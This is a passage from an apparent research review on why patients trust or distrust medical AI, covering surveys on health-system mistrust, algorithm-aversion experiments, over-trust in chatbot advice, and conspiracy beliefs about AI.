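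These respondents all had a regular place to go for care, so the sample leaves out people who had given up on doctors. People who already mistrust doctors may also be quicker to see discrimination in a brusque appointment, in which case mistrust would partly explain the discrimination they perceive. But other evidence suggests that the treatment really is worse. Anderson and Cintron cite an analysis that found Black patients suffered more safety failures, such as medication errors and infections, than White patients of the same age and gender in the same hospitals.

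The syphilis study was an American scandal, so the British survey helps test how much of the distrust it explains. In that survey, 76% of the Black parents agreed that health professionals do not take their ethnic group's complaints seriously, and only 7% thought their group received the same care as others. Their average score was slightly above that of the hospital patients in Seattle, although the two samples are too different for an exact comparison. These results make it unlikely that one American study explains the whole pattern, but they do not rule out history in general, because Britain has its own history of racism.

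Susan Reverby, a historian of the syphilis study, told The New York Times that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism, meaning unfairness built into how institutions work. If so, people who mention it to interviewers are partly talking about the present. Past and present treatment can both contribute to distrust, since someone who knows what doctors once did has more reason to suspect the worst when a doctor dismisses her pain, though hospitals can only change how they treat patients now.

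### From the health system to its software

Two of the stories Cueva and colleagues heard involve machines. One patient became suspicious of a therapist who came back to adjust his nighttime breathing device, and he later took it off and unplugged it. Another patient's brother, who had a pacemaker, worried that somebody might one day decide to turn off his heart. Both men were afraid of the people who controlled the machines, and neither seems to have thought his machine was badly made. A patient could likewise be afraid of AI because of who controls it.

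Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested how far distrust of medicine carries over to its AI. In June and July 2023 they surveyed 2,039 US adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. They asked whether people trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly, and whether they trusted it to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them. The four possible answers ranged from "not true" to "very true", and Nong and Platt counted the top two as trust. They found that 65.8% of respondents had low trust in their system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to protect them from harm by AI.

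The same people answered questions about their general trust in the health care system, which Nong and Platt scored from 0 to 12, with an average of 5.4. They also asked about discrimination in health care, how often people needed help with health information, and whether it is true that AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to a doctor. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to a yes-or-no answer while holding the others constant.

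This method gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Nong and Platt found an odds ratio of 4.29 for people with high general trust compared with people with low general trust. If, for illustration, 22% of people with low general trust also trust the system to use AI responsibly, the figure for people with high general trust is calculated as follows.

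- The odds for the low-trust group are 0.22 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.28.
- Multiplying by 4.29 gives odds of about 1.21 for the high-trust group.
- Turning odds back into a share gives 1.21 ÷ (1 + 1.21), or about 55%.

So in this example, an odds ratio of 4.29 means that people are two and a half times as likely to trust, not four times. The 95% confidence interval, the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 3.25 to 5.67. From the same 22% base, that corresponds to between 48% and 62% of people trusting.

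Experiencing discrimination was linked to lower trust in how the system uses AI, even among people with similar general trust. The odds ratio was 0.66, which would lower the 22% to about 16% and the 55% to about 44%. The results for protection from harm were similar, with odds ratios of 3.97 for general trust and 0.57 for discrimination.

The link with general trust partly reflects the subject of the questions. A person who is asked whether her health care system will use AI responsibly is mainly judging the system, so we would expect her general trust in it to affect her answer. The result is good evidence that people expect an institution to use AI about as well as it does everything else, but weaker evidence of what they think about the software itself.

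### Why Black respondents did not report lower trust

Black patients report more mistrust on the usual questionnaires, but in Nong and Platt's model Black respondents did not trust health systems less with AI than White respondents did. Their odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly were 1.25 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. For trust in the system to protect them from harm, the ratio was 1.37, just large enough to be statistically significant.

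These figures compare Black and White respondents who have the same general trust and the same experience of discrimination. If Black people trust health systems less because they have experienced more discrimination, then adjusting for discrimination removes the difference in question. Mundy and colleagues compare trust in doctors with and without the adjustment, and find a racial difference only without it. Something similar may have happened here, but Nong and Platt's table contains only the adjusted comparison, so we can't tell from it whether Black respondents as a whole had lower trust.

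The adjustment could also explain why the ratios came out slightly above 1. Among people with equally low trust in health care, White respondents may more often distrust it because of a general dislike of large institutions, which would extend to new technology, while Black respondents may more often distrust it because of particular experiences with doctors and nurses. The data can't test this explanation.

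In Al-Hasan and colleagues' liver cancer survey, Black patients were clearly more mistrustful than White patients, with 14.2% having high mistrust scores compared with 0.7%. The adjusted odds ratio was 19.2, but its confidence interval ran from 4.2 to 87.7 because only about two of the roughly 300 White patients had high scores. An estimate this imprecise shows the risk of reading too much into any single ratio.

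### What one survey at one time can't show

Nong and Platt surveyed each person only once, in the summer of 2023, and a cross-sectional study like this can't establish what causes what. Low trust in the health care system may make people distrust its AI. A cautious temperament, or a bad year with an insurer, may lower trust in both. Worry about AI may also reduce trust in hospitals that adopt it, though few people in 2023 can have known enough about hospital AI for this to be common.

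So the 55% in the worked example doesn't predict what would happen if a hospital persuaded its low-trust patients to trust it more. Their trust in its AI might rise a good deal or hardly at all. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, ideally while some hospitals changed how they treated patients and others didn't. Nong and Platt call for studies that follow people over time, and they suggest measuring comfort and experience with AI as well.

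### Whether education would cure distrust

Hospitals and developers often reason that people distrust medical AI because they don't understand it, so teaching them about it will build trust. Social scientists call this the deficit model because it attributes distrust to something the public lacks. Some evidence supports it. In the Pew survey, people with more education were generally more open to medical AI, and people in other surveys became more hopeful when researchers showed them a tool for detecting cervical cancer.

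Nong and Platt found no clear sign that people who know more about AI trust health systems more with it, as they should if the model were right. The odds ratio for a correct answer to their question about AI was 1.25, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.7. Starting from 22% trust, that would mean 26%, with a plausible range from 20% to 32%. Knowledge could still have a modest benefit, particularly as a single true-or-false question is a crude test of what people know about AI. But even 32% is well below the 55% associated with general trust.

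Health literacy, the ability to find and understand health information, was not linked to greater trust either. People who rarely or never needed help with health information were, if anything, less likely to trust the system to use AI responsibly, though that difference could be due to chance. Hall and colleagues also found no link between health literacy and either kind of mistrust in their cancer patients.

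General education does not reliably produce trust. Mundy and colleagues found that trust in doctors fell slightly with each step up in education. In Coker and colleagues' survey, Black women with a graduate or professional degree scored two points higher on the suspicion part of the scale than other women. Hall and colleagues, however, found that less-educated patients were more mistrustful on the Medical Mistrust Index. Findings on income are just as inconsistent. Higher-income adults were much more comfortable with AI in the Pew survey, but in Nong and Platt's model, people in households earning over $75,000 were less likely to trust the system to use AI responsibly. The questions differed, and Nong and Platt had already adjusted for general trust, which may itself rise with income.

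Patients can also lack knowledge because of a bad relationship with their doctors. Nearly a third of the patients in Hall and colleagues' study did not know the stage of their cancer. These patients tended to be more mistrustful, although the link was no longer significant after adjustment. Hall and colleagues suggest that not knowing may reflect poor communication between patients and the medical team. If so, a leaflet about cancer staging would inform patients without improving that communication.

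False beliefs contribute to distrust in some cases. White (2005), in *Misinformation and misbeliefs in the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, responded to Brandon and colleagues by arguing that misinformation about the syphilis study fuels mistrust. Someone who thinks the researchers infected the men is mistaken, because the men already had the disease. It would be right to correct her, but she would then know that government doctors watched men die of a treatable illness, which is also a reason for distrust.

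So the deficit model is right about distrust that comes from mistaken beliefs about the software, but teaching patients about AI does not address distrust of the hospital. Coker and colleagues asked 16 of their respondents what makes them trust a provider. They named transparency, time, a comforting tone, being treated as a human being and having their own knowledge taken seriously. One wanted a provider who did not see her as "just a file in a case". Learning more about AI would not give her that, and she might reasonably fear that AI will make such providers rarer.

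### Who has to change

Some researchers object to measuring patients' mistrust at all. Jaiswal (2019) asked who should carry the burden in *Whose Responsibility Is It to Dismantle Medical Mistrust?* A questionnaire that gives patients a mistrust score makes mistrust look like a property of the patient that doctors should bring down, like high blood pressure. Hospitals may then spend money on persuading patients instead of changing their own conduct. Jaiswal and Halkitis (2019), in *Towards a More Inclusive and Dynamic Understanding of Medical Mistrust*, summed up a collection of studies by writing that "social inequality drives mistrust". If so, lowering the score without reducing the inequality would leave the cause in place.

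The main reply is that mistrust affects patients whoever is to blame for it. Cueva and colleagues cite studies linking high scores on the group-based scale to less cancer screening, poorer use of medicines and lower COVID-19 vaccination. A clinic that refuses to measure mistrust will not know which patients are staying away. Measuring it doesn't have to mean blaming anyone. When three-quarters of a group say that doctors don't take their complaints seriously, it makes sense to check how doctors handle those complaints.

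The critics are right, though, that mistrust can be too convenient an explanation for racial differences. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites research on advance care planning, in which patients record their wishes for future treatment. Black and White patients complete such plans at different rates, and adjusting for mistrust did not narrow the gap. A hospital that attributes every racial difference to its patients' attitudes will miss other causes.

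Anderson and Cintron want to shift attention from patients' mistrust to institutions' trustworthiness, and they built a short questionnaire to measure it. One question is whether health care institutions will be held accountable if they harm the respondent. In a sample of 4,100 US adults, scores on the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.71 with trust in the people and organisations behind COVID-19 vaccines, compared with 0.14 for scores on the Medical Mistrust Index.

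Like the scale that Kuhlemeier and colleagues developed, this scale still measures what patients think. Anderson and Cintron accept that safety records, error rates and openness about decisions could in principle measure trustworthiness directly. Similarly, two-thirds of Americans doubted that their health system would use AI responsibly, but their answers can't show whether they were right. In most cases, neither they nor the researchers had seen any record of how the system was using it.

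## Why people judge a machine differently from a doctor

Some people would refuse a hospital's software even if they trusted the hospital completely. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over a machine's even when the machine's is as good or better. It is easy to confuse with distrust of the software's operator, because most real refusals could come from either.

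A thought experiment can separate distrust of a machine from distrust of the institution using it. Suppose a hospital lets a woman choose whether a radiologist or a piece of software reads her scan. A large trial has shown that both make the same number and kinds of mistakes in women like her. Both cost the same, and the hospital gains nothing from her choice. If she distrusts the hospital, she has as much reason to refuse its radiologist as its software. If she refuses only the software, she is objecting to the machine. Someone who distrusts an insurer's claims software may not object to the machine itself, since she might be just as wary of a human clerk whom the insurer rewards for refusing claims.

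### When the machine is as accurate, or more accurate

In ten experiments reported in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) described human and AI providers with the same kind of performance figures and measured what people chose. In one experiment, 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis from a human provider and 26% for one from AI, according to *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*. In another, people would pay more to switch from an AI provider to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

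Three of the experiments also varied accuracy. Participants compared provider X, who was always human, with provider Y, who was either another human or a computer. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured Y. When a human and a computer were equally accurate, people preferred the human. When the computer was more accurate, they preferred the computer, with average answers between 4.6 and 6.0. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed this out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and calculated that accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether Y was human. These averages contradict the statement in *Patients’ Perceptions* that most people preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis.

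Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that people weigh the drawback of a provider being a machine against its accuracy and price, and that they had never claimed people always reject AI. In their earlier experiment, people chose between providers that differed in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%), price ($20, $40 or $60) and whether they were automated. Being automated affected people's choices slightly more than accuracy and much more than price.

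The average penalty for being automated was about 30 points, but people differed widely, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 52. If the answers followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the machine, all else equal.

A German study also found that accuracy matters most. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) showed descriptions of hospital AI to 3,030 adults from a random sample. The descriptions varied in reliability, transparency, cost and independence from doctors. Reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in answers, transparency up to 4%, and cost and independence less than 2% each. But respondents wanted AI to be more reliable than current care, so equal error rates might not have satisfied them.

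### The fear of being treated as an average patient

Longoni and colleagues attribute people's aversion to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient. They found more resistance among people who saw themselves as more unusual. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when people were choosing for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The result about choosing for somebody else best supports this explanation, since a person who thought the software was simply bad at medicine should not want it for others either.

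The worry that software will overlook what is particular to a patient is partly mistaken. A radiologist also compares a scan with remembered cases, and software may take in more details about a patient than a hurried doctor does. But software can fail people who differ from those in its training data, and a patient usually can't tell whether she is one of them. Calling the tool's care "personalised" doesn't resolve her worry, which is reasonable until someone tests the tool on patients like her.

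### Thinking one knows how doctors decide

People often call AI a black box, but Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) argue in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people also think they understand how doctors decide when they mostly don't. In their first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, examines skin scans for cancer. They then wrote out the steps and rated their understanding again. Ratings for the doctor fell from 5.08 to 4.52, as participants found that they understood the doctor's method less well than they had thought, while ratings for the algorithm barely moved, from 3.99 to 3.83 (Cadario, 2020, poster).

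Cadario and colleagues gave some participants a short visual explanation of how a doctor or an algorithm assesses a mole. Participants who didn't see the explanation were less willing to use the algorithm than a doctor, by 0.57 points in one experiment and 1.08 in another. The explanation closed the gap in the first experiment and roughly halved it in the second. They also ran Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. An advertisement explaining that the app compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles had a click rate of 6.4%, compared with 3.3% for one without the explanation.

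In the survey by Nong and Platt, knowing a fact about AI had no clear link with trusting a health system to use it. Cadario and colleagues instead changed how well people felt they understood AI, which is easier to do than giving them knowledge. Their explanation contained no error rate, so it could have made an inaccurate app just as attractive. Software also still differs from a doctor because a patient can ask her doctor why he suspects cancer and then ask follow-up questions about his answer.

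### Whether machines learn from mistakes

People may also believe that a doctor learns from an error while a machine repeats it. The evidence for this in medicine is thinner. Pezzo and Beckstead cite a paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey whose title states that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Kühne and colleagues list five sources of resistance proposed by De Freitas and colleagues, including rigidity, the perception that AI is inflexible. Neither shows that this belief turns patients against medical AI.

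The belief that medical AI cannot learn from its mistakes is partly true. A scan reader that stays fixed between updates will make the same mistake on the next similar scan. When its developer corrects the mistake, every hospital that installs the new version benefits, whereas one radiologist's lesson may go no further than her own department. Whether the software improves therefore depends on its operator and developer, because someone has to report the error and the developer has to act on it. Their response also affects whether trust can recover after an AI error.

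### The same advice under different labels

Researchers can isolate the reaction to AI by giving everyone the same medical advice and changing only its stated author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) did this twice in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, first with 1,050 people from about 60 countries and then with 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Participants read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Some were told that the replies came from a doctor, some from AI, and some from AI and a doctor working together. All the replies were ChatGPT drafts that a physician had edited and checked.

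People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved. The differences were small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2 to 0.3. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. At a d of 0.3, a randomly chosen person from the "doctor" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the British experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). They found the advice equally easy to understand under every label, so the AI label did not lower every rating. About a fifth of each group saved a link to the service, with no clear difference between labels.

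A doctor's involvement did not help in Reis and colleagues' experiments, although it had removed the resistance in Longoni and colleagues' work. This may be because Longoni and colleagues described a human who makes the decision with AI's support, while Reis and colleagues described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revises.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) found a similar divide among 524 US adults. Asked what they would trust most for a complex diagnosis, 63% chose a doctor working without AI, 27% a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then checks it with AI, and 8% AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews. The sample was two-thirds male and unusually well off, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. In a Danish survey that Kühne and colleagues describe, the most important factor in choosing a hospital was whether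 doctors had final responsibility.

The lower empathy ratings relate to another proposed cause, the loss of human contact. The words were identical, so participants must have been reacting to the idea that no person was behind them. Reis and colleagues report that doctors who did not know the source have rated AI's replies as more empathetic than other doctors' replies. Software can produce kind sentences, but a patient may want to know that a person cares about her. Other patients may prefer not to face a person, and Longoni and colleagues suspect that many people would choose an algorithm for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted diseases.

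More recent work confirms the effect of the label and finds that the content matters about as much. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 US adults that advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, credibility averaged 3.53 for the human, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Advice that sounded intuitive scored 3.46, while accurate advice that went against common expectations scored 3.12. This gap was wider for chest pain than for diet.

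Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent. The link was weak (a correlation of 0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. The questions measuring scepticism were mostly about confidence in managing one's own health, not about expecting hospitals to mistreat one's group. Still, the result suggests that distrust of doctors can sometimes lead patients to favour a machine, at least one they don't associate with a particular hospital.

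### Doctors who use AI

Distrust of medical AI extends to doctors who use it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults rated invented advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, and others stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People rated doctors who used AI for any of these purposes as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic than doctors whose advertisements did not mention it. Their willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 out of 5 to 3.32 for administrative use and to about 3.15 for the clinical uses.

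In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 1,030 US adults in November 2025, this time comparing a doctor who used AI with one who "never" uses it. People were less willing to book with the doctor who used AI or to follow that doctor's treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. The doctor's age, gender and race made no clear difference.

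An advertisement that mentions a doctor's use of AI gives people almost nothing else to judge the doctor by. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients generally expected their opinion of their own doctor to stay the same if the doctor used AI, and some thought it might improve. Kühne and colleagues also describe a British experiment with 730 adults by Nurek and Kostopoulou, in which people were more satisfied with doctors who used a diagnostic aid. The aid listed possible diagnoses and suggested a test, but left the decision to the doctor. The penalty for using AI is therefore probably larger for doctors in advertisements than for doctors whom patients know, though it still matters when patients choose a new doctor or learn that AI was used in their care.

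### Trusting AI too much

The same public can also trust AI advice more than it should. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* notes that some studies found non-experts preferred algorithms to human judgement. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) combined a survey of 142 people with a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted texts written by AI more than texts written by health professionals, however the texts were labelled, but they also trusted texts labelled as human more than texts labelled as AI.

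In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when medical advice is poor. They took questions and doctors' answers from an online health forum and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Physicians sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. In the first of three experiments, each with about 100 people, participants guessed whether a doctor or AI had written an answer and were right about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. They were as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

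In the second experiment, people rated how trustworthy each answer was without knowing its source. Accurate AI answers averaged 4.26 out of 5, inaccurate AI answers 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but people did not rate the inaccurate AI answers lower than the doctors' answers, and they were about as willing to follow them.

Several limitations weaken these results. The "low accuracy" answers included some that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. The doctors' answers were hurried forum posts, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. The participants were imagining someone else's illness, and GPT-3 is long out of date. Bad answers from newer models are still hard to spot, though, because readers lack medical training. In *But it sounded confident*, participants often but not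 always recognised wrong advice from a chatbot, and disclaimers made them only slightly more willing to seek a second opinion.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to work through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or with whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times higher than theirs. Chatbot users were no better than the comparison group at deciding whether to stay at home or seek care.

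Some of the failure came from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. People also struggled to choose among the suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those on people's final lists, so people chose little better than at random. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

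Participants had little basis for telling good suggestions from bad, and many ignored good ones, so their problem wasn't simply over-trust. *What's the Difference?* (2026) similarly argues that in self-diagnosis generally, lay users have few independent ways to check a recommendation.

AI advice also affects real care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long randomised experiment at a large Chinese public hospital, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, in which patients could consult a chatbot before seeing the doctor. Where the chatbot affected patients' and doctors' decisions, it moved them toward its advice. This is a benefit when the advice is good, but bad advice can have severe results. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalised with bromide poisoning after following advice on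 eating less salt.

A single case can't show how common such harm is, and most people don't follow a chatbot's advice over their doctor's. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients whose doctor and chatbot disagreed rarely sided with the chatbot, and most asked for clarification. People who consult a chatbot and never see a doctor are probably in greater danger.

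### Whether familiarity shrinks the effect

In a 2024 survey of 10,035 US adults, reported in The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds*, only 15.1% trusted AI with a diagnosis as much as or more than a human. Those who had used AI chatbots were significantly more likely to trust it that much. This may mean that experience builds trust, or that people who already trusted AI were the first to try it.

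The experiments give little sign that experience with AI closes the gap between how people judge humans and machines. Landrum and colleagues found that people with more AI experience gave higher ratings to every source, including the human nurse. In the 2026 experiment by Reis and colleagues, people under 45 penalised doctors more heavily for using AI than older people did, although younger people tend to know AI better. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits the Pew finding that adults under 30 have become more pessimistic about what AI will do for patients' health.

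The gap has not obviously shrunk as AI has spread, either.

| Source | Published | Participants | Comparison | Gap in favour of the human or the doctor without AI (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | 2024 | 1,230 UK adults | Advice labelled as a doctor's or as involving AI | At least 0.31, willingness to follow it |
| Reis and colleagues | 2025 | 1,276 US adults | Advertisement silent about AI or mentioning it | 0.28 to 0.41, willingness to book |
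| Landrum and colleagues | 2026 | 1,502 US adults | Human nurse or "AI nurse" | 0.58, perceived competence |
| Reis and colleagues | 2026 | 1,030 US adults | Doctor who never uses AI or one who does | About 0.55, willingness to book |

The last figure is converted from the published test statistic. The rows can't establish a rising trend, because the later experiments measured different things or tested a starker contrast. To find out how familiarity with AI affects patients' views, researchers would have to follow the same patients before and after they start encountering it in their care.

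### Which reactions are mistakes

Reis and colleagues call the lower ratings for AI-labelled advice an "anti-AI bias", but a lower rating isn't always a mistake. The woman in the thought experiment knows that the error rates are equal, but the participants in the label experiments didn't. Most of them could not check the advice themselves, so its source was useful evidence about its quality. Someone who had heard that chatbots invent facts could sensibly rate an unknown chatbot's advice as less reliable than a doctor's. It would be a mistake to keep doing so after seeing good evidence that the chatbot was as accurate.

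Kühne and colleagues' respondents wanted software to be better than a doctor, which can also be reasonable. A radiologist's colleagues may not share her blind spots, so they might catch her errors. A fault in a widely used tool can affect every hospital that runs it, and a second copy of the same software won't catch the resulting errors.

The women Coker and colleagues interviewed also wanted to be listened to. This is a preference about care, and a lower error rate does not satisfy it. A patient who accepts a slightly higher risk of error in order to be heard is no more irrational than one who chooses a kind doctor over a brilliant, brusque one. She does need to know how much accuracy she is giving up, but she need not give up any if the software reads the scan and a doctor has time to discuss it with her. Wanting a person to have final responsibility is similar, because a patient can question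 a doctor and complain about one.

People make a mistake when they overestimate how well they understand doctors, and another when they follow a chatbot because its answer reads well. The same person can make both, refusing a well-tested scan reader at the hospital and acting on a chatbot's poor answer at home. Labelling the source of advice would not fully protect her. Landrum and colleagues' participants marked down accurate advice about chest pain because it sounded wrong, whether it came from a nurse or a machine.

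## When suspicion becomes conspiracy belief

A conspiracy belief is the belief that a powerful group is secretly acting together to cause harm. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's scan after its software rates her as low-risk. She suspects that the insurer bought the software to save money, which is ordinary suspicion of a motive and doesn't require her to think that anyone acted in secret. Her suspicion becomes a conspiracy belief if she concludes that the insurer, the developer and the regulator have secretly agreed to deny care to people like her.

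Conspiracy mentality is a lasting tendency to explain events as the result of conspiracies. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, note that people who believe one conspiracy theory are typically more likely to believe another, which suggests a stable trait. A patient who believes a conspiracy theory about her insurer but none about vaccines or elections has a conspiracy belief without much conspiracy mentality.

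### Whether such beliefs are irrational

Some conspiracies are real. A participant in the Alabama syphilis study who suspected the doctors of hiding something would have been right. So a belief isn't mistaken merely because it alleges a conspiracy. If the person who holds it has made a mistake, it must be in how they handle the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether conspiracy beliefs are irrational as a class. Generalists think something is wrong with conspiracy theories as such, so a sensible person can usually dismiss one without examining it closely. Particularists think each theory has to be judged on its own evidence. Charles Pigden, a particularist, argues that history is full of plots, so anyone who accepts the ordinary account of it already believes many conspiracy theories. Quassim Cassam, a generalist, replies that the theories people usually call conspiracy theories are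 speculative and amateurish, and mostly serve as political propaganda. Brian Keeley, whose position is in between, thinks that nothing rules out conspiracy theories in advance, but that a theory which survives for years without good evidence forces its believers to distrust more and more people, until hardly anyone is left whose word could count against it.

Part of this dispute is about words, and psychologists' definitions differ in the same way. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) count any explanation of major events by secret plots of powerful actors as a conspiracy theory, whether or not it is true. Stein and colleagues describe conspiracy theories as explanations that defy common sense or publicly presented facts, which makes them suspect by definition. Stein's definition is awkward in medicine, because before 1972 the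 truth about the syphilis study would have counted as a conspiracy theory.

Keeley's point is more useful for judging an individual case. A patient who believes that a hospital is hiding its software's error rate may change her mind if an outside body publishes it. If she instead decides that the outside body is part of the plot, and would decide the same about any other, no evidence could change her mind. Stein and colleagues warn that efforts to make AI more transparent could backfire in this way, because some people may take them as proof of a conspiracy. But rejecting one piece of evidence doesn't show that someone reasons this way, since it is sensible to doubt an audit that the developer paid for.

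### Threat, control and the need for an explanation

In the usual psychological account, people who feel that they or their society are under threat look for the cause, and a story about hidden enemies gives them a simple explanation of a confusing situation and someone to blame. Feeling powerless or out of control is also linked to conspiracy belief. Ballot and colleagues describe a loop in health crises, in which fear spreads conspiracy beliefs and people who hold them are more likely to refuse vaccines and ignore protective measures, which makes the crisis worse.

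Illness can supply each of these ingredients. A patient with a serious diagnosis faces a threat she may not understand and depends on strangers to deal with it. If she learns that software she has never seen contributed to a decision about her care, she has one more thing to make sense of. Some people already combine medicine and AI in their conspiracy beliefs. Stein and colleagues mention claims that COVID-19 vaccines contain AI nanotechnology or tiny chips for worldwide surveillance.

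Medical conspiracy beliefs in general are common. The political scientists Eric Oliver and Thomas Wood reported in 2014 that 37% of US adults agreed that the FDA was deliberately keeping natural cures for cancer from the public under pressure from drug companies. About half agreed with at least one of the six medical conspiracy theories they asked about. Their data predate the pandemic, and agreeing with a survey statement takes little conviction. Ballot and colleagues reported that when American participants in a later experiment could name any conspiracy theory they believed, about 8% chose one about health, while 15% chose the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Many people may half-believe in a suppressed cancer cure without giving it much thought.

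### What makes people suspect AI of a plot

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, studied which features of AI lead people to conspiracy beliefs about it. Their four studies, with 1,897 people, examined the belief that powerful people are using AI to control the public and the belief that AI itself is trying to do so. They expected more conspiracy belief about AI that seems autonomous, meaning it works without human instructions, and less about AI with high "interdependence", meaning its interests match those of its users.

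In the first study, a survey of 300 Americans, people who saw AI as more autonomous agreed more with conspiracy statements (a correlation of 0.32), and people who saw its interests as matching those of humans agreed less (−0.19). How intelligent AI seemed made no clear difference. Perceived transparency had a correlation of 0.00 with conspiracy belief, which counts against the idea that explaining algorithms would calm suspicion. But the transparency questions included whether lay people can easily understand AI's decisions. They didn't measure whether organisations are open about how they use AI, which may matter more to someone who suspects a plot.

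In the next three studies, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of an invented product. Two studies used ShopWise, which recommends purchases in a shopping app, and one used ChatBanker, a bank's chatbot. The descriptions varied in whether the product needed input from its users and whether it served the users' interests or the company's. Participants then rated conspiracy statements about the product from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

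| Product and participants | Needs user input | Works without it | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both features raised conspiracy belief in all three experiments, by half a point to one point. Every average stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the descriptions mostly turned firm disagreement into weaker disagreement. In the last experiment, whose interests the product served accounted for about 14% of the variation in Chinese participants' answers but only about 1% in American participants' answers. Americans still held more conspiracy beliefs overall, which Zhao and colleagues link to Americans' greater concern about privacy.

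Perceived threat to society explains part of these effects. By a rough calculation from the last experiment, it accounts for a little over a third of the effect of autonomy and about two-thirds of the effect of whose interests the product served. The two earlier experiments were less consistent. Threat clearly explained only some of the effect of autonomy in the shopping experiment, and only some of the effect of conflicting interests in the banking one. The order of cause and effect is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues varied the product descriptions but only measured the feeling of threat. Someone who already believes that companies are using AI to control society will naturally think that AI threatens society.

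Fear for oneself mattered less. In the first survey, people rated the threat of AI to themselves at 1.89 out of 7 and the threat to society at 2.82. When Zhao and colleagues considered several explanations together, neither personal threat nor powerlessness explained the link between AI's features and conspiracy belief. Lack of control explained a small part of that link, and only for autonomy. The account that fits general conspiracy belief therefore fits AI only in part, and a patient who is frightened about her own illness won't necessarily become more likely to suspect a plot.

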